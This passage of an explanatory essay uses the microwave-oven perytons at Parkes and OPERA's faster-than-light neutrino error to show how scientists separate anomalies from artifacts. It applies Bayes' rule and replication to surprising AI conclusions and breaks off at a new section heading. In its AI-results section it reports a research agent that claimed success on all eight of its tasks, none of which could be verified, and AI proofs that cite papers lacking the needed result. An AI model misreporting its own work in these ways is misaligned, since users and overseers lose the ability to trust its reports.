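# How science tells real anomalies from artifacts, and what this teaches about checking surprising AI conclusions

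## Anomalies, artifacts and why AI conclusions raise the same question

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what well-supported theory or past experience leads researchers to expect. Some anomalies are discoveries, while others are artifacts, which are results that the instrument, sample or analysis produced and that researchers mistook for facts about what they were studying. Scientists have several ways to tell the two apart, such as repeating the study, using a different instrument, testing the apparatus on cases with known answers, and tracing the causes of the result. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which sometimes surprise informed people with conclusions reached in ways that nobody can fully follow. Two kinds of radio flash detected by the Parkes telescope in Australia show how closely an artifact can resemble a discovery.

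### Two kinds of flash at one telescope

Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, reported a radio flash lasting less than five milliseconds. The Parkes dish had recorded it in 2001 during a survey of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, and an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, came across it years later while inspecting the archived data. Its frequencies had arrived one after another. Radio waves that cross thin ionised gas travel more slowly at low frequencies, so a pulse from far away reaches Earth as a downward sweep. The delay in seconds between a high frequency and a low one is roughly

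$$\Delta t \approx 4150 \times \left(\nu_{\text{low}}^{-2} - \nu_{\text{high}}^{-2}\right) \times \text{DM}$$

with the frequencies in megahertz. DM, the dispersion measure, counts the free electrons along the line of sight, so a large value suggests a long journey. The flash had a dispersion measure of 375 in the customary units, which works out at a delay of about 0.355 seconds across the receiver's band. The gas of the Milky Way should have contributed only 25. Lorimer and colleagues concluded that the source lay far outside our galaxy, at a distance of up to about three billion light-years.

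No known source could produce such a flash at such a distance. Even the brightest pulses of the Crab pulsar, a young neutron star, are about a trillion times less energetic, according to Bailes (2022) in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts*. The flash was also more than 100 times above the survey's detection threshold. Astronomers who find one very bright source expect to find many fainter ones, but the data contained none. They observed the same spot for 90 hours and saw no repeat. Either the flash was a one-off event of unheard-of power, or Parkes had picked up some obscure interference.

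Interference soon became a more plausible explanation. In *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*, Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues (2010) searched 1,078 hours of older Parkes data and found 16 pulses. Most swept downward in frequency much as the 2001 flash had, with delays clustering around 0.36 seconds. These pulses clearly came from the ground. The Parkes receiver covers 13 neighbouring patches of sky at once, and a distant point source can appear at similar strength in at most three of them, but these pulses appeared in all 13. They occurred only in daylight, and some had kinks that interstellar gas would not produce. The team named them perytons, after a mythical winged elk that casts the shadow of a man, and left open whether the 2001 flash was one of them. According to the review *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), some astronomers came to suspect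 that all such flashes were artificial.

The main source of the perytons was in the staff kitchen, about 100 metres from the telescope. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues had calculated that the source was more than four kilometres away, which seemed to rule out faulty equipment at the observatory. Their calculation assumed that ripples in the signal arose because the waves had taken several paths to the dish.

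Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, traced perytons to microwave ovens with the help of a new monitor that covered a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope's receiver. The telescope detected three perytons in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor also detected emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, where microwave ovens operate. The team then ran the ovens on the site with a mug of water inside. On 27 February they got one peryton, which may have come from another oven that someone was using, and on 12 March they got none. On 17 March they stopped the ovens by opening the door before the cycle had finished. The kitchen oven produced three bright perytons, each at the instant the door opened, with dispersion measures of 400 to 410. Opening the door this way produced a peryton about half the time.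 How the oven produced a sweeping signal remained unclear.

This finding also ruled out an oven as the source of the 2001 flash. The telescope was pointing almost due south, so its own dish blocked the line of sight from the kitchen. An oven in the visitors' centre did have a clear line, but its perytons had dispersion measures of only about 190 to 260, and the flash arrived at 5.50 in the morning, when the centre was closed.

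By then other astronomers had found more flashes. Thornton, Stappers and colleagues (2013), in *A Population of Fast Radio Bursts at Cosmological Distances*, reported four from Parkes, all well away from the plane of the Milky Way. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024), in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts*, recall Bailes's relief when the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico also detected one. In 2015 the Arecibo source flashed again, and its repeats allowed Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *The direct localization of a fast radio burst and its host*, to fix its position and rule out an origin in our galaxy. *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources, all detected by a single Canadian telescope. Their cause is still poorly understood. The 2001 flash has never recurred, so nobody can test it again. The case for it rests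 on its resemblance to a class that others have since established and on the fact that the ovens can't explain it.

Astronomers could also have made the opposite mistake and missed a real signal, because a filter strict enough to remove every artifact will remove some discoveries too. The 2001 flash overloaded the electronics where it was strongest, and the software that screens out interference wrongly discarded it. The team found the main signal only because they followed up its weaker traces in neighbouring patches of sky.

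### What makes a result an artifact

Experimenters deal with artifacts constantly, but Talia Dan-Cohen, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, found no standard definition of them in the philosophy of science. She and the philosopher Carl Craver worked one out, which Moore (2022) describes in *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts*. The causal part of the definition starts from the idea that an instrument should connect the thing under study to the reading by a regular chain of causes. An artifact arises when, in Craver's words, "a deviant causal process" enters the chain and disrupts the connection. The pragmatic part is that which processes count as deviant depends on what the researcher is trying to learn.

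Their example is the sonogram, an image of the inside of the body made from sound echoes. Kidney stones produce sparkles in the image, although nothing in the kidney sparkles. To an anatomist who wants to know what the organ looks like, the sparkles are artifacts. To a doctor looking for stones, they are a result, because they show that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way. The definition handles this case well. A purely causal definition could not distinguish the anatomist's artifact from the doctor's result, because the machine, the patient and the chain of causes are the same for both. Once the doctor has chosen the question, whether a stone caused the sparkles is a matter of fact that the doctor can get wrong, so the pragmatic part of the definition does not make artifacts a matter of taste.

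The perytons also fit the definition. They are artifacts to an astronomer looking for distant sources, but an engineer looking for interference at the observatory would count them as valid detections of an oven door being opened. They also show how broadly "the instrument" has to be defined, because the receiver worked as intended and the deviant process began in a kitchen.

Feest (2022) argues in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* that artifacts are errors of reasoning. Experimenters use background assumptions to infer a result from their data, and an artifact is the conclusion they reach when one of those assumptions is false and they don't know it. At Parkes, the risky assumption was that a pulse with that sort of sweep must have crossed a lot of ionised gas. Feest regards this account as compatible with Craver and Dan-Cohen's.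 Its practical advantage is that a sceptic can list what the inference assumes and test those assumptions one at a time.

### Chance, fraud and wrong predictions

Chance sometimes produces a striking but misleading pattern, which tends to vanish when somebody repeats the study. An artifact, by contrast, comes back for as long as whatever causes it persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) discusses the mesosome, a structure that microbiologists repeatedly saw inside bacteria through electron microscopes from about 1960 to 1983. They eventually showed that the chemicals they used to preserve the cells were producing it.

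Fraud differs from both anomalies and artifacts because somebody knows the data are false, whereas a researcher who reports an artifact is the first to be misled by it. This matters for checking because an honest colleague who borrows the same apparatus will probably reproduce an artifact but probably not fabricated data.

In other cases the measurement is right and the prediction is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) notes that the theoretical calculation, the experimental result and the comparison between them can each be wrong. With the 2001 flash, astronomers' expectations were wrong. They had known of no radio flash nearly as powerful because they had barely looked for single pulses from beyond our galaxy. A faulty result can also go unnoticed because it agrees with the prediction. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, measuring a magnetic property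 of the electron, stopped looking for errors when they obtained the value their model required. Repeated measurements later converged on a different value.

### Strategies for validating a result

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ian Hacking asked how people come to believe what a complicated instrument shows, and gave two answers. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of experiment, added seven more for cases where Hacking's can't be used. The examples below come from the encyclopedia's entry on physics.

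Hacking's strategies are:

- Intervene on the object and see whether the expected change appears, as when a biologist stains a cell and watches for the colour.
- Look with a different kind of instrument, since two unlike devices would hardly produce the same false pattern.

Franklin's are:

- Check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena, such as the familiar spectral lines of hydrogen.
- Check that it shows artifacts that ought to be there, such as the spectrum of the oil in which a chemist has suspended the sample.
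- Eliminate the plausible errors and rival explanations one by one.
- Ask whether any malfunction could produce results with such a structure: a flawed telescope might have shown Galileo spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that obeyed Kepler's laws.
- See whether an independently well-supported theory explains the result, as theory had predicted the mass of the W particle.
- Use an apparatus that itself works on well-supported principles, as a radio telescope does.
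- Use statistics to judge whether chance could have produced the result.

Neither philosopher's strategies guarantee a correct result, in any fixed combination. Experimenters have applied them carefully and still published results that later proved false. The Parkes team needed several of them. The wide-band monitor was a second instrument, opening the oven door was an intervention, and the blocked line of sight eliminated a rival explanation. The early tests also show how a check can fail when the people running it haven't guessed the right conditions. If Petroff and colleagues had stopped on 12 March, they would have had some reason to think the ovens were not the source.

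### Opaque AI systems as instruments

Dan-Cohen came to the subject through a dispute at a Princeton laboratory, where two synthetic biologists were in a position similar to that of many people who now use AI. They spent months trying to persuade reviewers that their main finding was real, but one reviewer called it an artifact. The biologists did not know exactly how they had made the new thing they were describing, and part of their claim was that nobody needed to know.

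An AI system is opaque when people cannot fully follow how it gets from input to conclusion. Most of today's systems are opaque because nobody writes down the rules by which a neural network reaches its answers. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's numbers, often many billions of them, until the outputs fit the training examples well. Someone with access to the system can list every number and multiplication behind an answer and still not know why the system gave that answer. Researchers who study the insides of such systems can explain parts of the computation. Many systems also describe their reasoning in words, but the description is another output and may not match the process that produced the answer. Because of commercial secrecy, customers usually see less than developers do.

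Someone who receives a surprising conclusion from such a system is therefore in much the same position as an astronomer looking at a sweep on a screen. The conclusion may reflect the world, or it may come from a quirk of the training data, the wording of the question or some flaw in the system, and on its face it will look the same in each case.

Opacity alone is no reason to reject a surprising AI conclusion. Hacking pointed out that biologists kept trusting microscope images after Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the instrument by showing that it depends on diffraction, the bending of light around small objects. Petroff and colleagues identified the ovens as the source of the signals without knowing how they produced the sweep. But one of Franklin's strategies, relying on a well-supported theory of the instrument, is harder to apply to AI. Astronomers understand the principles of a radio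 telescope well enough to know what sorts of error to look for. Users of a large neural network have no comparably strong theory for predicting where it will go wrong, so they have to rely more on outside checks.

### Four kinds of AI conclusion

How much the opacity matters depends on what the system has concluded, and it helps to sort surprising AI conclusions into four kinds.

People can check some AI conclusions directly. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can verify every step. If it writes code to merge two databases, its user can run the code. These checks work regardless of how the system found the answer, but they depend on having asked for the right thing, since code can pass every test and still do something its user never wanted.

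Other surprising AI conclusions are predictions, some of which can soon be checked. If a system forecasts that a river will flood on Thursday when human forecasters expect a dry week, everyone will know by Friday whether it was right. But a single success may be luck, and people who have to act now on a prediction about the year 2100 can't wait to see whether it comes true.

A third group consists of patterns claimed in data. Bailes and others built machine-learning software for the Molonglo telescope in Australia that identifies fast radio bursts as the data arrive. A burst flagged by such a program is open to the same doubts as the one Lorimer and colleagues reported in 2007. A pattern can be present in the data and reappear on every run even if its source is interference from a microwave oven.

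Finally, some judgements have no agreed test, such as a system's advice that a hospital should stop offering a treatment whose benefits and burdens patients weigh differently. The idea of an artifact is hardest to apply here, because Craver and Dan-Cohen's definition presupposes that the researcher is trying to learn something about which a reading can be right or wrong. But people who disagree about the right advice can still detect some faults. For example, if the advice changes when somebody lists the same options in a different order, the order has influenced it.

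## How much evidence a surprising claim needs

When an experiment gives an unexpected result, either the world is not as people thought or something has gone wrong with the experiment. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a way to choose between the two in his 1748 essay "Of Miracles". He asked when a reasonable person should believe a witness who reports a miracle, which he defined as a violation of a law of nature. All the past experience that supports the law counts against the report, so Hume advised accepting it only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken than for the event to have happened. He thought no report of a miracle had met this standard.

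Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, replied in 1767 that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. For example, readers believe a newspaper that prints the winning number in a large lottery, even though the chance that this number would win was far smaller than the chance that a newspaper gets something wrong.

A simple calculation shows why readers are right to believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number. Suppose the lottery has 50,000 tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong number one time in three. If its mistakes fall evenly on all the losing tickets, it will print any particular losing number only about once in 150,000 draws. It prints the winning number two times in three, so a number is 100,000 times as likely to be printed if it won than if it lost. This outweighs the 50,000 to 1 odds against the number and leaves odds of 2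 to 1 that the report is correct, which is the newspaper's usual reliability.

Price's example works because a mistaken newspaper report is no more likely to give one number than another. Miracle reports are different, because people who are credulous or want to impress others tend to report miracles in particular. Judging a report requires estimating how often people would make that report if it were false, and the witness's general error rate may be a poor guide to this.

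The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized a shorter version of Hume's advice in 1980, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Symmetry's *How not to be fooled in physics*, the physicist Jonah Kanner compares seeing a car outside your house with seeing a dragon there. You'll probably believe your eyes about the car, but you'll want to check the dragon. The maxim is sensible but leaves unclear what makes evidence extraordinary.

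### Bayes' rule

Price had also edited and sent to the Royal Society an essay by his late friend Thomas Bayes, and the rule that now carries Bayes's name makes the maxim exact. For a claim H and evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence is extraordinary, in Sagan's sense, when this ratio is very large.

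The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to cover every way the evidence could appear if the claim is false, including chance, faults in the apparatus, mistakes in the analysis and fraud. Physicists usually state the strength of a result in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from what they expected. Converting sigma into a probability gives the chance that the errors the experimenters have thought of and estimated would produce a deviation at least that large. This probability leaves out the errors they have missed, and one such error produced a famous anomaly in physics in 2011.

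### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending neutrinos through the Earth's crust to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so rock does not stop them. On 23 September 2011, physicists from OPERA, a detector at Gran Sasso, announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive sooner than light would have. That would violate Einstein's theory of relativity, which a century of tests had supported.

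Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) early. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team added up the recorded shapes of the proton pulses and looked for the time shift that best matched the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. They synchronised the two sites with satellite receivers and atomic clocks, and the Swiss and German national measurement institutes checked the link. The team knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, and their monitoring detected a seven-centimetre shift of the Italian site caused by an earthquake in 2009.

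The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic error, which covers known imperfections in the equipment and method, was 7.4. Combined, they come to about 10 nanoseconds, which makes the result a six-sigma deviation. A deviation that large in that direction would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. The team nevertheless declined to interpret the result and asked other physicists to look for mistakes.

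Other evidence already counted against OPERA's result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. OPERA's seemed to exceed it by 25 parts in a million. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow pointed out that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by giving off electron-positron pairs. ICARUS, a neighbouring detector in the same beam, looked for these pairs and found none.

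In the autumn CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, so the OPERA team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. CERN's page *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that about 20 neutrinos again arrived early. This ruled out the statistical matching of long pulses as the cause, but the new test used the same clock and cables as the old one.

The fault was an optical cable that was not plugged in properly. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 as 40,996 nanoseconds, give or take one, and had confirmed it with a portable atomic clock in 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February they had traced the extra delay to the cable. Too little light was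 reaching the device that turned the signal into an electrical pulse, so the pulse built up slowly and crossed the trigger level late. The detector's clock therefore started each count late and gave every neutrino a time stamp that was too early.

A second, smaller fault worked in the opposite direction. The master clock reset itself every 0.6 seconds, and between resets it ran fast by 124 nanoseconds per second, so time stamps became gradually too late. According to Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, the two faults together account for an error of about 60 nanoseconds.

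Cosmic rays helped to date the timing error. A few of the particles they create, called muons, had crossed both OPERA and another Gran Sasso detector, LVD, and each detector had recorded the time. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 of these crossings to show that OPERA's clock was out of sync from August 2008 to December 2011. The calibrations of 2006 and 2007 were correct when the team made them, and the error arose later.

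ICARUS had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds from the moment expected at light speed, with errors of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. ICARUS's timing was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. Both experiments used the same satellite link between the two laboratories, so a fault there would have skewed both measurements. But the ICARUS team separately calibrated the path that brought the timing signal underground, which happened to be where OPERA's main fault lay.

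In June 2012 CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, announced that OPERA, ICARUS and two other detectors at Gran Sasso had all measured a neutrino speed consistent with that of light. He said the result was "what we all expected deep down". After correction, OPERA's original measurement showed the neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, with errors of 7 to 8 nanoseconds from each source, which is compatible with zero.

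By then OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, had resigned after votes of no confidence. The physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the team hadn't done the decisive checks before going public. This was a fair question, since the last measurement of the fibre's delay was four years old. Ereditato replied that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for others to examine. The team had at least presented the result as an unexplained anomaly rather than a discovery.

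### Why more sigma would not have helped

Bayes' rule explains why so many physicists were unmoved by six sigma. Suppose someone gave odds of one in a million that neutrinos can outrun light by this much. Suppose also that in an experiment as complicated as OPERA's there is one chance in a thousand that some unknown fault mimics the effect, and that if the effect is real the experiment will almost certainly show it. Then

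$$\text{odds after the result} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{0.001 + 0.000000001} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The denominator is the chance of a fault plus the chance of a six-sigma fluctuation. The result has made the claim a thousand times more credible, but the odds are still a thousand to one against it. Someone who forgot about unknown faults would leave out the 0.001 and get odds of a thousand to one in favour.

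Now suppose the team collects so much data that six sigma becomes ten. The chance of a fluctuation falls from one in a billion to less than one in a hundred billion trillion. But the sum in the denominator only falls from 0.001000001 to 0.001, so the odds improve by one part in a million. More data of the same kind barely helps, because the chance of a fault makes up nearly all of that sum. To improve the odds much further, the team has to reduce that chance by looking for faults, or add a measurement that is unlikely to have the same ones.

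The million and the thousand are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the prior odds. If physicists had put the odds of the effect at one in a hundred, the same experiment would have raised them to ten to one in favour. Someone who ignored the prior odds would also have had trouble choosing between OPERA and ICARUS, because each result was strong evidence against the other. The ICARUS result alone differs from OPERA's early arrival by between five and six sigma.

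Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about reports on catastrophic risks, such as the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability provided that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

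$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. OPERA's figure of one in a billion likewise held only if the team's list of errors was complete.

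Ord and colleagues offered rough evidence that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that an argument is wrong. In one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly in rounding and copying. These figures come from other kinds of work and don't transfer directly to physics, but they make it hard to believe that any single argument has less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

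Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument yields a probability as low as one in a billion, uncertainty about the argument is likely to raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. They accept that for middling probabilities it might just as well lower the estimate. They also recommend a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, because both would then have to fail.

### How often measurements disagree

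There is also direct evidence on how often unknown faults affect measurements. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each of which scientists had measured at least five times. Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs. For two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ with stated uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, the size of the disagreement is

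$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

The value of z exceeded 5 far more often than the about six times in ten million expected if the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed a bell curve.

| Measurements | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
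| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically 0% |

If errors followed a bell curve, disagreements between measurements above ten sigma would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer than those above five. In particle physics, they were only six times rarer. A larger deviation is therefore much weaker evidence against error than its sigma suggests.

Measurements of fundamental constants disagreed even more often than most, so careless work does not explain this. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the mistaken assumption responsible. The most consistent group of measurements came from leading national laboratories that regularly compare their methods. Even in that group, Bailey estimates that about one result in a thousand would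 be more than five sigma off. The worked example assumes the same fault rate, which is probably too low for a new and difficult experiment.

These rates don't exactly equal the chance that a discovery is false. Each comparison involves two measurements, either of which may be the faulty one, and researchers probably check a startling result harder than a routine one before they publish it. But Bailey argues that a typical measurement has few truly independent checks behind it, because researchers can't change all the people, methods and equipment at once.

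### Five sigma and the look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists by convention claim a discovery only at five sigma, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 3.5 million that the known background would fluctuate so far. Many sciences accept one in twenty. Physicists use a stricter threshold mainly because they look in so many places. They typically search for a new particle by plotting how many collisions occur at each energy and looking for a bump, which can appear anywhere. Anyone who inspects enough plots will find impressive bumps in pure noise, a problem known as the look-elsewhere effect.

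*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the five-sigma convention. If physicists examine 100,000 possible bumps a year, chance alone will produce a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years, but more than a hundred three-sigma bumps every year.

For a single search, physicists can now calculate the correction. When the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, the bump in its data was 5.9 sigma at the energy where it appeared. The team had searched a wide range of energies, which made a fluctuation somewhere in the range about 100 times more likely, and the corrected figure was 5.1 sigma. It is harder to decide how much searching to correct for. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), Louis Lyons notes that the correction could cover other energies in the same plot, other plots in the same analysis,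 or every analysis by the same collaboration. He advises choosing before looking at the data and stating the choice. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (2026) adds that nobody can easily count how many plots physicists at the collider have examined.

Experience partly justifies this caution. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a signal at an energy of 750 gigaelectronvolts that two detectors at the collider recorded, one at 3.9 sigma and the other at 3.4, and that disappeared when more data came in.

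Five sigma also leaves room for underestimated errors. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that if the true error is several times larger than the experimenters think, an apparent three-sigma effect may be nothing. That margin was too small for OPERA. Robert Cousins objects in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) that a single threshold ignores how extraordinary the claim is. Physicists partly allow for this in practice. They often accept three sigma as evidence for a process that established theory predicts, such as the production of Higgs bosons in pairs, and *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* says that faster-than-light neutrinos call for more than the usual level.

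### A million tests by AI agents

AI makes the look-elsewhere effect worse because it makes looking cheap. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents each test 100 possible patterns in some data, and that each agent reports any pattern that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. If none of the patterns is real, the expected number of false alarms is

$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

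If the tests are independent, about 950 of the agents will have at least one to report. Each can present a result that appears to meet a standard fifty times stricter than the usual one in twenty, and a reader who sees only one of the reports cannot know about the other 999,900 or so tests. If a hundred of the million patterns were real and the agents detected all of them, about ten in eleven reports would still be false.

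A stricter threshold fixes this part of the problem. At five sigma, a million tests would produce on average 0.3 false alarms. The people in charge of the agents can also log every test so that they know how many were run, which particle physicists can't easily do for their whole field. But a strict threshold doesn't protect against a fault in the data that all the agents share. Such a fault could produce a pattern strong enough to pass any threshold, and thousands of agents might find it and agree.

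### How often AI results survive expert checking

Applying Bayes' rule to an AI system's conclusions requires a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong when it claims to be right. The best figures from 2026 are for mathematics, and several come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not yet published.

In the first round, in February 2026, the companies and other participants ran their own systems, and the organisers did not grade the solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of the ten solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system.

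The second round was more rigorous. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, without human help, and gave each of the 39 solutions to at least two specialists who did not know which system wrote it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor revisions. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the system that did best by the paper's own comparison, with six correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, answering a single query, solved four of the nine problems on which the two could be compared. The organisers had chosen problems that slightly weaker models failed in preliminary tests, so the systems would probably do better on average research problems.

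Referees noticed that the AI solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones too quickly, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the needed result. A reader who judges a proof by how careful it looks will therefore tend to be reassured by the detail in the routine steps, even though the hardest steps need more checking.

Scores rose in the third round, in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees judged each submission, and that the five systems got nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems right. The system that got three right submitted only five answers and declined the other problems, so three-fifths of its answers were correct. For someone deciding which claims to believe, a system that can hold back its doubtful answers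 is more useful than its total score suggests.

Checks by other AI systems are less dependable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model that submitted proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave full marks to four of the proofs and one point out of seven to each of the other two. Two separate AI evaluations had credited those two as well.

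A correct answer can also fail to be a discovery. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a study in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open, after which human experts evaluated its output. Thirteen turned out to have solutions, but eight of these were already in the literature and only five seemed to be new. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four.)

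Evidence outside mathematics is thinner. In *Kosmos* (2025), expert scientists checked a sample of statements from an AI system that analyses scientific data and literature, and judged roughly four in five to be supported. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the successes could be verified. If a system reports success whether or not it has succeeded, the report has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is not evidence of success.

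None of these figures measures how often surprising AI conclusions in general hold up. The First Proof problems had known answers, so if a correct solution surprised anyone, it was because a machine produced it. The rates also vary widely between systems that appeared in the same month. But they do show that for many systems the chance of an undetected error is still tens of per cent, far above the tenth of one per cent assumed in the worked example, so a system's assertion alone can't make an improbable claim credible.

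A sufficiently good check can establish even a very improbable claim. Mathematicians have good reason to distrust any announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because so many earlier attempts failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the help of AI, in a form that computers could check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and several independently written checking programs had accepted it. A false proof would have had almost no chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio was large enough to overcome very long odds.

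### Whether low prior odds would bury true discoveries

Critics of Hume and Sagan worry that requiring stronger evidence for surprising claims protects whatever scientists already believe. For decades, most geologists thought continental drift was very improbable, and they were wrong. If experts can demand more evidence just by calling a claim unlikely, they might never have to accept anything new.

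Under Bayes' rule, strong enough evidence will overcome any prior odds above zero, and two people who start far apart will end up agreeing if they accept the same likelihood ratios. Low odds are also no reason to stop investigating. Physicists who were almost sure that OPERA was wrong still rearranged CERN's beam to test its result, because it would have mattered so much if it were right.

The objection is stronger when it concerns where the prior odds come from. Relativity had survived many precise tests that could have contradicted it, so long odds against faster-than-light neutrinos were reasonable. Astronomers in 2007 had hardly looked for radio flashes from beyond our galaxy, so they had much less reason to doubt that such flashes existed, even though both claims may have felt equally outlandish. People who call a claim improbable should be able to point to past tests or searches that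 could have detected the effect and didn't.

Researchers' expectations also seem to affect their measurements. Bailey found that in physics, two measurements of the same quantity agree better when they are published close together, which suggests that researchers are influenced by recent results or share methods. If experimenters stop checking once they get the expected answer, as Einstein and de Haas did, their readers will count the same prior opinion twice, once in the published figure and again when they judge it. Experimenters can avoid this by publishing what they measured, with the errors they know of, even when they don't believe the result. The OPERA team did this, so readers could apply their own prior odds.

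## Replication: what repeating a result shows

When people doubt a surprising result, they usually want somebody to replicate it, but they use that word for four checks that catch different errors. A checker can rerun the original analysis on the original data, analyse the same data afresh, repeat the study on new data, or test the same claim with a different design.

| What the checker does | Errors it can expose | Errors it will probably miss |
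|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same analysis on the same data | Slips in coding, copying and record-keeping | Nearly everything else |
| Reanalyses the same data afresh | A conclusion that depends on one analyst's choices | Chance patterns and faults in the data |
| Repeats the study on new data | Chance, fabricated data, a one-off fault | Faults in any method or equipment that the repeat copies |
| Tests the claim with another design | Faults peculiar to the original method | Faults that both designs share |

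The OPERA team repeated its test on new data, using short pulses, and reproduced the timing error because it kept the same equipment. A test with a different design would have caught more errors, but when such a test fails to reproduce a result, the failure is harder to interpret because the two designs may not test quite the same claim.

### How often social-science findings survive

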